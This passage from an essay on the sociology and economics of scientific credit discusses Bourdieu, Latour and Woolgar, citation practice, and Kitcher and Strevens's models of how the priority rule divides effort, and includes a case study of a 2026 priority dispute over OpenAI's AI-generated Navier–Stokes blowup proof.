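Latour and Woolgar's model fits any motive, which they count as a strength. Someone who wants tenure and someone who wants to cure a disease both need grants, data and papers. But for that reason, we cannot use the model to identify scientists who would give up credit to work on something they thought mattered more, as a funder choosing between applicants might want to do. The evidence also comes largely from one well-funded laboratory, where the TRF dispute had left people unusually preoccupied with credit.

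### Bourdieu's scientific field

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had already compared scientists to investors, and he put more emphasis on power. *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès* (Bourdieu, 1975) describes science as a "field", a system of social positions whose occupants compete for scientific authority, which combines technical ability with social power. Bourdieu treats recognition as a form of capital, which he calls symbolic capital. Scientists accumulate it through their work and can use it to obtain posts and resources, and to influence what others regard as good science.

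Bourdieu's boldest claim is that nobody can cleanly separate a scientist's technical competence from their social authority. In *O campo científico*, Bourdieu (1976) argues that knowing a researcher's place in the academic hierarchy, such as their university, contaminates every judgement of their ability. Huber and colleagues' experiment with a laureate's name supports him, but it worked only because they could change the name without changing the manuscript. Authority can therefore be separated from the quality of the work in principle, even if reviewers rarely manage it.

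Authority also affects which problems count as important. Bourdieu argues that researchers see a problem as important when they expect others to recognise it as important. A contribution to such a problem brings more symbolic profit, so researchers crowd into it. The crowding reduces what each can expect to gain, and some move to less prestigious problems with fewer competitors. Researchers therefore spread out according to where they can win recognition. If work on cassava diseases brings little prestige, researchers will stop moving into it well before cassava gets as much attention as wheat, even if the two matter equally.

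Those who hold a lot of capital can also change the definition of good science. Bourdieu's example is the heads of large research bureaucracies, who present large sample surveys and statistical analysis as the standard for all research. Their organisations are better equipped for this work than a lone scholar is. Guillemin's fourteen criteria had a similar effect, although he was not yet a dominant figure. After 1963, the physiologists who had led the field found that its most admired problem required chemistry they did not do.

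Priority disputes can also be arguments over what good science is. In Bourdieu's account, they are often between a scientist who first noticed an anomaly and one who later explained it with a theory. To decide who made the discovery, the community must decide whether observation or theory matters more, and each side prefers the answer that favours its own skills.

Functionalist sociology explains an institution by what it does for a society as a whole. Merton's account of rewards is functionalist because it explains the priority rule by its contribution to the growth of knowledge. Bourdieu objects that a scientific community is not a single agent with one interest. He suspects that the arrangements sociologists describe as serving science mainly serve the people at the top. He regards the norms of science as a flattering picture that dominant scientists have an interest in promoting, especially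 to their competitors.

Latour and Woolgar agree with Bourdieu that norms explain little, but they accuse him of ignoring what scientists produce. They say he never explains why one scientist should want another's results. They allow that this omission might not matter in a study of high fashion, but call it "absurd in science". The somatostatin example shows they are right, because clinicians wanted it for its ability to suppress glucagon, and its discoverers' authority would not have helped those clinicians if it had lacked that ability. Bourdieu's account works better where results are hard to check or slow to prove useful, since scientists then have to rely more on reputation.

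### Citations as persuasion and as symbols

If scientists need to be believed, they have a reason to choose their references carefully. Gilbert (1977), in *Referencing as Persuasion*, argues that authors cite earlier papers largely to convince readers that their own results are sound and important, so they prefer papers that their readers already respect. For Merton a citation repays an intellectual debt, but on Gilbert's account an author may cite a famous paper instead of an obscure one to which they owe more. This need not be dishonest. If the readers are good judges, an author who wants to persuade them will mostly cite good work.

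Guillemin's and Schally's groups used citations very differently in their papers on the isolation of TRF. Guillemin's group cited its own work in the area 103 times and Schally's 25 times, while Schally's group cited its own 47 times and Guillemin's 39 times. Schally's group almost always cited Guillemin's work to borrow from its findings or confirm them. Guillemin's group mostly cited Schally's work to dispute it, and relied on Schally's papers only where they had confirmed its own results. A citation count would treat all of these citations as credit.

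In *Cited Documents as Concept Symbols* (1978), Henry Small proposed that scientists use well-known papers as standard symbols for ideas. He examined how chemists referred to highly cited papers and found that different authors usually cited a given paper for the same idea. An author can then use a citation like a technical term, to stand for a method or a fact, without having learned anything from the paper.

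Something similar happened to TRF. From 1970 to 1975, scientists cited the papers on its isolation 870 times, and almost 80% of those citations went to just eight papers, published between January 1969 and February 1970. Many of the citing authors came from neighbouring fields and wanted to use TRF in their own experiments, so they needed only one or two references to establish what it was. Few of the citations went to the years of purification work that made the final papers possible. Later, as the structure became common knowledge, authors who relied on it increasingly left out even the eight papers, while the number of articles about TRF kept growing.

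### Significance and competition among rivals

Both accounts seem to rule out a significant result that nobody recognises. Bourdieu ties importance to what others are likely to acknowledge, and Latour and Woolgar tie the value of information to demand. These claims plausibly describe how scientists choose their work, but they fail as definitions of significance because a community can overlook an important result, and Schally overlooked one in his own laboratory.

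Latour and Woolgar themselves say that he would have found TRF's structure in 1966 if he had trusted his data, which makes sense only if TRF had that structure before anyone accepted it. They admit that they struggled to describe research without implying that scientists discover things, and they blame the way people usually write about science. A simpler explanation is that scientists do discover things. Latour and Woolgar also argue that a fact holds only where people have set up the equipment and methods to reproduce it, just as a train runs only where someone has laid rails. This explains why checking a fact takes so much work, but not why laboratories that do that work get the same answer.

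Bourdieu is more willing to say that science produces reliable knowledge, and he thinks competition explains how. In an independent field, scientists can get recognition only from other scientists, who are also their rivals and so the least inclined to accept a claim without examining it. Appealing to outsiders discredits them. Physicists who announced discoveries in the *New York Times* annoyed their colleagues, and the editor of a leading American physics journal said he would reject papers whose contents had already appeared in the daily press. In *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason*, Bourdieu calls this scrutiny by rivals a "crisscrossing censorship", in which scientists pursuing selfish strategies correct one another. In a later book, quoted in *Science of Science and Reflexivity*, he argues that this explains scientific progress without "some kind of founding miracle".

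The TRF case gives Bourdieu's argument mixed support. Burgus delayed his announcement until he had evidence that no rival could dispute, and the structure he published has held up. But the mistaken idea that TRF was not a peptide survived from 1966 until the Tucson meeting, and the only serious rival had abandoned his own correct result because of it instead of challenging it. Rivals were few partly because the cost of entry had driven the others out. Bourdieu's mechanism needs several competitors able to check a claim, but the concentration of capital he describes tends to reduce their number.

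Even when the mechanism works, it tests whether a claim is true, not whether it matters. Rivals could establish that Burgus had the right structure, but they were poorly placed to judge whether it had been worth eight years and millions of sheep and pig brains, because their own careers depended on the answer. Harris thought committing the whole field to chemistry was a mistake, but as a physiologist he had his own interest in the matter. Bourdieu concludes that a scientific field has no impartial judge of what deserves a high rank, and he considers it naive to ask panels of experts to rank universities, problems or methods. People outside the field sometimes have a standard that does not depend on its hierarchy. For example, a doctor who treats diabetes can find out whether somatostatin suppresses a patient's glucagon without knowing who isolated it or what endocrinologists think of them.

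## The 2026 priority dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, had a priority dispute with the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They disagreed about how OpenAI had come to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, how its staff had treated the two mathematicians, and who deserved credit for what. Hardly anyone doubted the result, because a computer had checked the proof within a day of its discovery, whereas endocrinologists had argued for years over whether anyone had the right structure for TRF.

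### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

where *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (internal friction) and *f* is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

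Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the Navier–Stokes equations always have solutions in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. The alternative is "blowup", in which the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with $1 million for each solution. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description, which gives four versions of the problem, labeled A to D. A proof of A or B would show that smooth flows stay smooth, and a proof of C or D would show that they can break down when a smooth force acts on them.

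OpenAI's system proved C and D. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that, for every positive viscosity, a fluid starting at rest can reach unbounded speed in finite time while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into an ever thinner thread, speeding up as it shrinks. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can run the check.

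The hard part is keeping the force smooth. One can choose a flow that blows up and define *f* as whatever force balances the equation, but that force usually becomes infinite too. In OpenAI's solution, the other terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the leftover force stays smooth. The theorem does not settle whether a viscous fluid can blow up with no outside force.

The result has no immediate practical use, since real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says the result matters because it is surprising that such a simple law permits singularities even in an idealized fluid.

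Quanta also traces the approach to Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most specialists were following a method from 2013, in which researchers simulate a possible blowup on a computer and then prove that the numerical errors are too small to matter. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation used no computers. He and Córdoba combined an infinite series of "layers", each a well-behaved solution, into a cascade that blows up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. By 2023 they had used the method to prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The remaining step was to make the force smooth, which Buckmaster and Alpöge did for the Euler equations and OpenAI's system did for Navier–Stokes.

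Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. In the main text of its announcement, OpenAI credits Leray but does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

### From a rumour to a proof

The dates below come from Buckmaster's public statement and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and neither side disputes them.

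| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge, working with several AI models, obtain blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations. |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean and start turning it into something people can read. |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model. |
| 1 September | OpenAI staff hear that someone has solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set the new model to work on all the open ones. |
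| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge have results and will post them shortly. |
| 5 September | OpenAI's system finds the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started. |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check. Buckmaster speaks twice with OpenAI researchers, including Sébastien Bubeck. |
| 7 September | Just before midnight, Buckmaster announces the pair's results. |
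| 8 September | About 12 hours later, OpenAI announces its proof. |

The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium Prize Problem was wrong. They believed they had a proof of blowup for an easier version of Navier–Stokes and were still checking it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company tried the problems because of the rumour and was curious whether its own model could do the same. Its researchers ran the model as thousands of agents, copies that work independently and send one another messages. They gave different groups different versions of each problem, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas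 between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents. Bubeck put the cost of computation at several million dollars.

The rumour contained no mathematics, but its suggestion that AI could now solve such problems, and that a competitor had already done so, was enough to redirect a very large effort. OpenAI chose its list of targets by fame, taking the open Millennium problems and a few others it considered "high-impact". The Clay Institute had published its list of the problems mathematicians regarded as the great ones 26 years earlier. OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes because the Euler solution showed that the model could make progress there, not because the problem was more famous than the others on the list. An equally important but little-known problem would have had no chance of being chosen, however easy it might have been for the model.

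The race also made the published work worse. Buckmaster had planned to spend weeks rewriting the AI-generated proofs, but he and Alpöge released them early once he knew that OpenAI had heard about them. He apologized for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

### Where the accounts conflict

Buckmaster published his account of the calls alongside his results, and Bubeck replied on 8 September. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* notes that no independent body has tested either account.

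The most serious disagreement about the calls concerns authorship. Buckmaster wrote that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck says he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from his own work. Bubeck says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and that he said it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. The two accounts may describe the same remark, since Buckmaster also recalls a proposal that he alone write up the Navier–Stokes result, which would have left Alpöge's name off that paper but not off the Euler paper. If so, Bubeck was not trying to take away credit that Alpöge had earned, but rivalry between companies still helped to determine who could be an author.

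Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his own career. Bubeck says he was responding to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press. He has apologized for the wording and says he withdrew it at once.

Bubeck had told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster objects that a whole team worked on it. According to OpenAI's announcement, people chose the problems, moved the agents and decided which ideas to circulate, which supports Buckmaster on how the work was organized. Bubeck answers that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics. Both accounts can be accurate if the team organized the work but contributed little to the mathematics.

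The hardest disagreement to resolve is about data. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether the new model had access to those sessions or had been trained on them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer his question about training. He stresses that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and says they accessed no specific user data. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

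Buckmaster was suspicious partly because almost nobody else was attacking the problem with a smooth force, and he thought a model given only the problem statement would be unlikely to take that route within days. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the official problem includes the forced versions, and OpenAI says it assigned separate groups to all four versions. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, where they may have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. OpenAI points out that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and that its Euler theorem has no outside force while theirs does. These differences count against copying but cannot exclude a small benefit from training data. Settling the matter would require knowing which OpenAI products the pair used, whether the terms allowed training on their data, and what the agents' logs contain.

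The uncertainty affects other researchers too. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. In Merton's account of the seventeenth century, authors like Boyle stopped hiding their results because they could publish quickly. Researchers who think a competitor might learn from their drafts have a reason to return to secrecy.

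### Who was first?

The priority rule gives a fairly clear answer when applied theorem by theorem. Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, as OpenAI acknowledges, and OpenAI was first to prove it for Navier–Stokes. Lean removed the usual wait for other mathematicians to confirm a proof.

A strict priority rule gives no credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who supplied the method. They had a strategy, but their force was rough, so they came first in neither of the September results. As in the disputes between observers and theorists that Bourdieu describes, naming a winner means deciding which contribution matters more. Fefferman thinks the method matters more and gives most credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, although they did not finish the proof.

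Merton's argument about multiple discoveries leads to a similar view. If someone else would soon have proved the theorem, OpenAI's contribution was to prove it earlier. Buckmaster and Alpöge were already working on versions with viscosity, so OpenAI may have brought the proof forward by only months, though nobody can know. Few others were pursuing Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, and without it both proofs might have come much later. By this reasoning, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa probably contributed the most.

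The priority rule also assumes that a discovery has an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, includes the principle that results belong to specific authors, who take credit for them and responsibility for their correctness. The Navier–Stokes paper has one named author, "OpenAI". According to Bubeck, the people who directed the work lacked the expertise to contribute to the mathematics, so they could be first without being authors in the declaration's sense.

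OpenAI was willing to give up much of the credit. Bubeck wrote in his first message to Alpöge that the pair would receive all the academic accolades. OpenAI believed at the time that they had also solved Navier–Stokes. After learning that they had solved the Euler problem instead, OpenAI still offered to let them announce first and to suggest that they receive the Millennium Prize, according to Altman. Buckmaster declined its proposals. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize.

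OpenAI gave up little by making the offer. A university scientist needs recognition to get the next grant, as in Latour and Woolgar's credibility cycle, but OpenAI wanted the public to know what its model could do, and it could achieve that with somebody else's name on the paper. The offer is troubling for anyone who uses credit as evidence, because if Buckmaster had accepted, a later hiring or prize committee might have seen him as the lead author of a famous proof that he had not found.

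### The medallists' declaration and its critics

On 11 September, twenty-five Fields medallists published a declaration about AI in mathematics. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argue that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned", because the companies treat open problems as a benchmark while mathematicians want understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists call problem-solving only a "tool and proxy" for insight, and they fear that rapidly producing true-or-false answers will destroy the conditions in which new ideas grow. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to cite earlier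 work.

Terence Tao's signature attracted attention because he had long been optimistic about AI. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months earlier. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within days.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that it treats understanding as the right goal and problem-solving as a means to it. He thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and that mathematics has benefited from having both. He says his own attitude is close to that of Jacob Tsimerman, another medallist who did not sign. Quanta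 Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that Tsimerman most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to models, but says it has never paid him.

Other critics accused the profession of rewarding what it now deplored. Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, argues that mathematicians have always cared most about who got there first. He asks whether a mathematician would lose more sleep over a colleague about to reach the same result or one who cannot follow the argument. One eminent mathematician told him about working through the summer holidays to publish a construction that an AI model had produced, because anyone else who asked the model would get the same answer. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, makes a similar argument in *Two responses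 to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He writes that departments count papers and citations, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing what departments reward.

Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, disputes the medallists' statement that mathematicians nurture students and ideas with great care. One of his examples is Olga Ladyzhenskaya, who in 1958 proved that two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flows stay well behaved. She was shortlisted for that year's Fields Medal but did not win. The committee's records show that it ruled out its favourite, Friedrich Hirzebruch, because he was doing well and did not need encouragement. Medals awarded on this basis are a poor ranking of the work, though a committee can have good reasons for choosing this way.

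Zibrowius and Doğan are right about the incentives, but this does not defeat the medallists' main argument. When only people could prove hard theorems, rewarding whoever was first also encouraged understanding, since the winner nearly always had to understand the proof. An AI system can now supply a proof before anyone understands it. This is an unusual form of Goodhart's law, in which priority became a less reliable measure of understanding because a new kind of competitor could be first without it. The medallists identify this problem but, as Doğan complains, propose no change in how their own institutions give credit.

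Proofs and Prompts printed Doğan's reply alongside one from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who is less worried. He compares solving famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once brought great rewards and is now trivial with satellite navigation. He argues that if AI can solve celebrated problems with enough computing power, those problems were not so difficult after all. He may be right about that, but a problem's difficulty is not the same as its significance. Sailors needed to know their longitude, not how to calculate it, whereas for a theorem with no immediate use, the understanding may be most of the value.

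### New rules for credit

Complaints about attribution started before the Navier–Stokes proof. In August, *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett, 2026) reported mathematicians' objections to ten AI-generated results that OpenAI had released over a weekend. A group called AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release such work, and had received more than 600 replies by the end of September. It published its advice as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026).

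AGMAI would prefer companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use. If they continue, it asks them to search the literature and cite whoever first introduced each idea, even when the model found it independently. Under that rule, OpenAI would have to cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for any of their ideas in its proof, whether or not its agents had read their papers. AGMAI also wants companies to deposit results in repositories they do not control, to disclose the model, prompts, time and estimated cost, and to pay for making the proofs understandable to people.

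Another recommendation is that a company releasing many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones its models failed to solve. Merton had noticed that historians seldom learn how many teams tried and failed. With a count of failures, mathematicians could tell a model that solves half the problems it tries from one that solves one in a hundred.

These recommendations have no force unless companies or journals adopt them. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, urges journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. Such a requirement would at least bind authors who want to publish there.

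OpenAI tried a different arrangement for its next major result, a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. Before release, it asked five outside experts to review the proof and the fairness of its attribution. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that the proof had passed their tests but that the earlier work it rests on "is not properly credited". They also found that the theorem OpenAI first submitted to Lean was slightly too weak to establish what it had announced. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the right statement and find out whose ideas it uses. The experts think a short delay for these checks is worthwhile, but they released the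 rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed, because they thought physicists as a whole should decide on any policy of delay.

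## Strevens's model of how credit for being first divides effort

Scientists mostly choose their own problems, partly with an eye to the credit they can expect, whereas a few researchers at OpenAI could move thousands of agents from one problem to another. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2003) argues that the priority rule, which rewards only the winner of a race, improves scientists' choices by leading them to spread themselves over competing research programmes in roughly the way that benefits society most. He builds on an earlier model by Philip Kitcher, which shows why a community may need some of its members to work on the less promising idea.

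### Kitcher's chemists

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so every chemist uses X-rays. Each chooses sensibly, but because they all choose the same method, none of them finds the structure, which only model building would have revealed.

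Kitcher thinks stubborn people have saved real communities from this. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that no available force could move a continent, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Joseph Priestley defended the phlogiston theory of combustion long after most chemists had given it up. He was wrong, but Kitcher thinks chemistry still benefited from someone giving the old theory every chance.

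Kitcher argues that a person who only wants to hold true beliefs has no reason to spend years on a theory that is probably false until they consider what everyone else is doing. This is his answer to the objection that scientists can believe one theory and work on another.

A wish for credit can supply such a reason. In a neighbouring country, Kitcher's chemists are "ruthless egoists" who care only about winning a prize for the structure. If a method works, each chemist using it has an equal chance of the prize. Choosing a method is then like buying a ticket in a lottery that may not pay out, where the chance of winning falls as more people hold tickets. A chemist who is one of *n* people using method 1 gains by switching to method 2, which *m* people already use, if

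p₂(m + 1)/(m + 1) > p₁(n)/n

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each method succeeds with a given number of people.

An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose twenty chemists are looking for a structure, and the chance of success is at most 60% with X-rays and 30% with models. With n chemists, a method's chance of success is p(n) = P(1 − e^(−n/2)), one of Kitcher's formulas, where P is the method's maximum, so a few chemists are enough to get close to it. Suppose also, as Kitcher does, that the two methods cannot both work, so their chances add up. If all twenty chemists use X-rays, their chance of finding the structure is 60%. The best split is eleven on X-rays and nine on models, which gives 89.4%. Chemists seeking the prize settle at fourteen on X-rays and six on models, which gives 88.5%. At that point a chemist using X-rays has a 4.3% chance of the prize and would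 have 4.2% after switching, so nobody moves.

How much a community gains by dividing its effort among methods depends on how each method's chance of success changes as more people join it. Kitcher finds that a community should divide if it is large, if the methods need few people, or if their prospects are similar. A method that needs a critical mass is harder to start, because one chemist who joins it alone has almost no chance of success. Everyone may therefore stay where they are, even though ten people moving together would all do better. The search for the structure of TRF needed a critical mass, since a team that could process only a few hundred hypothalami had no realistic chance. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory, whose director can switch methods and take the graduate students along.

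Strevens reaches a similar result for theories. If scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory, they will divide roughly in proportion to the evidence. If two theories have probabilities of 51% and 49%, about half the scientists will work on each, whereas scientists who simply chose the more probable theory would all work on the same one.

### Success functions and the planner's rule

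Strevens calls the relation between the number of scientists on a programme and its probability of success a success function. Suppose a planner has N scientists to divide between two programmes. Success in programme 1 would be worth V₁ to society and success in programme 2 would be worth V₂. The success functions are s₁ and s₂. If the planner assigns *n* scientists to programme 1, the expected benefit is

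V₁s₁(n) + V₂s₂(N − n)

To find the best *n*, the planner looks at what happens when one person moves. Moving someone into programme 1 adds about V₁s₁′(n), where s₁′ is the increase in the probability of success from one more scientist. It also costs about V₂s₂′(N − n), the loss to programme 2. As long as the gain exceeds the loss, the planner should keep moving people. At the best split they are equal:

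V₁s₁′(n) = V₂s₂′(N − n)

Scientists are best divided between programmes when the last scientist in each adds the same expected benefit. This rule requires diminishing returns, so that each extra scientist adds less than the one before. But if one programme is so promising that even its last scientist adds more than anyone could elsewhere, everyone should join it. Where a programme needs a critical mass, the last scientist in each can also add the same expected benefit at the worst split.

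### Why the second discovery earns nothing

The planner could get the same result without giving orders by choosing the right rewards. Strevens treats every system of scientific rewards as a way to allocate people, and asks which system does it best.

Strevens considers a scheme called Marge, which rewards scientists in proportion to what they add to their programme's probability of success. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, explain that a scientist using it would work out how much joining a programme would raise that probability, then multiply by the total reward. If the reward is proportional to the social benefit, this product is the quantity that the planner compares. Scientists seeking the largest reward would therefore join the programmes the planner wants them to join.

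The other main scheme, Priority, is the priority rule itself. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) quote Strevens's description of the rule as rewarding "actual achievement", not effort or talent. This seems harsh on a team that finishes a close second, but Strevens defends the rule as suited to races in which several programmes have the same goal.

In such a race, benefits do not add up. If two programmes are trying to make the same vaccine, society needs only one of them to succeed. Strevens (2011), in *Economic Approaches to Understanding Scientific Norms*, says of these cases that the second discovery "brings nothing at all". If the programmes succeed or fail independently and the vaccine is worth V, the expected benefit is

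V[1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)]

and the planner's rule becomes

s₁′(1 − s₂) = s₂′(1 − s₁)

A scientist in programme 1 now makes a difference only if programme 2 fails, so the planner multiplies s₁′ by (1 − s₂). If programme 1 has the better prospects, work on programme 2 is more likely to be redundant than work on programme 1. The planner should therefore put more people on the stronger programme than if both successes counted.

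A scheme that paid for every success would reward scientists in the weaker programme even when the stronger one had already delivered the vaccine. The priority rule, which rewards only the first success, discourages scientists from joining the weaker programme because they would expect to lose the race. According to Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, this is the heart of Strevens's case. Scientists divide themselves between the programmes under either scheme, but more of them join the stronger one under the priority rule.

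In another invented example, twenty scientists can each take one of two routes to a vaccine, with maximum chances of success of 60% and 40%. Each extra scientist on a route raises its chance of success by a tenth of the remaining gap to its maximum. Scientists are rewarded in proportion to what they add to their route's chance of earning a reward, and if both routes succeed, each is equally likely to be first. Rewarding every success puts twelve scientists on the stronger route and eight on the weaker. Rewarding only the first success puts thirteen on the stronger route, and the planner would put fourteen there.

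So Priority moves people toward the best split, but not far enough. When both routes would have worked, the winners still collect the full prize, although society would have had the vaccine without them. This fits Strevens's claim, which is only that the priority rule comes close to the best allocation. The choice of split also matters little in this example, since all three give about a 56% chance of a vaccine. With maximum chances of 80% and 40%, the best split would raise the chance of a vaccine by about two percentage points compared with rewarding every success.

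### When an equal chance at the prize draws too many people

Strevens's scientists earn what they add, but Kitcher's have an equal chance at the whole prize, and the difference can change the result. As an illustration, suppose ten scientists can each choose one of two separate problems. Solving one is worth 100 to society and solving the other is worth 50, and credit matches those values. Every scientist has an independent 10% chance of solving the problem they choose. The chance that at least one of *n* scientists solves it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so the expected benefit is

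100(1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 50(1 − 0.9¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

| Scientists on the problem worth 100 | Scientists on the problem worth 50 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 65.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 66.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 66.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 65.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 61.4 |

The best split puts eight scientists on the larger problem and two on the smaller. But if everyone working on a problem has an equal chance at the whole prize, all ten choose the larger problem. Each can then expect 65.1 ÷ 10, or about 6.5, while a scientist alone on the smaller problem can expect only 5, and less if anyone joins.

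Under Marge, the split of eight and two is stable. The eighth scientist on the larger problem adds 4.8 to the expected benefit and would add only about 4.1 as the third on the smaller one. The two scientists on the smaller problem would also lose by moving. The lottery leads to a different split because it rewards each scientist with the group's average contribution instead of what that scientist adds. With diminishing returns the average is higher, so popular problems look more attractive than they should. A planner would send the eighth scientist in a growing community to the smaller problem, but under the lottery nobody would work on it until the community had seventeen scientists. The same effect put fourteen of Kitcher's chemists on X-rays when eleven would have been best.

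The example also differs from Strevens's main case because it has two goals, so both solutions are useful. His result for a single goal holds approximately if a programme's members share its credit according to what they contribute. That may describe a large collaboration fairly well, since its members know who did what. It fits less well when separate laboratories follow the same approach and only one can publish first. Each laboratory then holds something like a ticket in Kitcher's lottery, and the priority rule will tend to attract too many laboratories.

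### What scientists would have to know

Scientists can respond to the incentives in these models only if they know a great deal. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg 2010) lists the conditions: there is a fixed set of projects, and everyone knows each project's rewards, success function and current staffing. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that scientists often know how many others are working on each project. They accept that the small community looking for the structure of DNA may have known this, but most fields have too many scientists, too far apart, for anyone to know what they are all doing. In their simulations, scientists who can see only nearby colleagues' choices crowd into the easier project.

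Kitcher anticipated some of this and replied that the exact probabilities idealize ordinary judgements, such as a sense that too many people are using a method. That is reasonable for a field in which people meet often. But ordinary judgements can be badly wrong, as when OpenAI redirected its agents because of a false rumour, or when Schally gave up a correct result about TRF because he believed his rival.

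Shaw (2018), in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, objects that the models of Kitcher and Strevens assume we can predict the content of future research. If we can't, nobody could write down the success functions, however well informed. Shaw proposes that funders distribute money by lottery. His objection is strong against calculating the best split, but weaker against Kitcher's basic point, since a scientist needs only a rough idea that one approach is crowded and that another might work.

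In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens examines how his earlier argument could fail. He considers several causes of herding, in which one programme attracts far more researchers than it should. Crowding limits herding, because each newcomer can expect less credit than the last. But he admits that crowding cannot fully correct a bias. If scientists overrate one kind of programme, too many will still join it. He also discusses goals that overlap only in part. Two cures for a disease may each help some patients whom the other does not, so the second cure is worth less than the first but still worth having. A rule that gave no credit for the second cure would then draw too few people to work on it.

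### When the first result may be wrong

The claim that a second discovery is worthless assumes that the first one is correct. Romero argues that this assumption is often false in experimental science, because peer reviewers don't repeat the experiments they assess.

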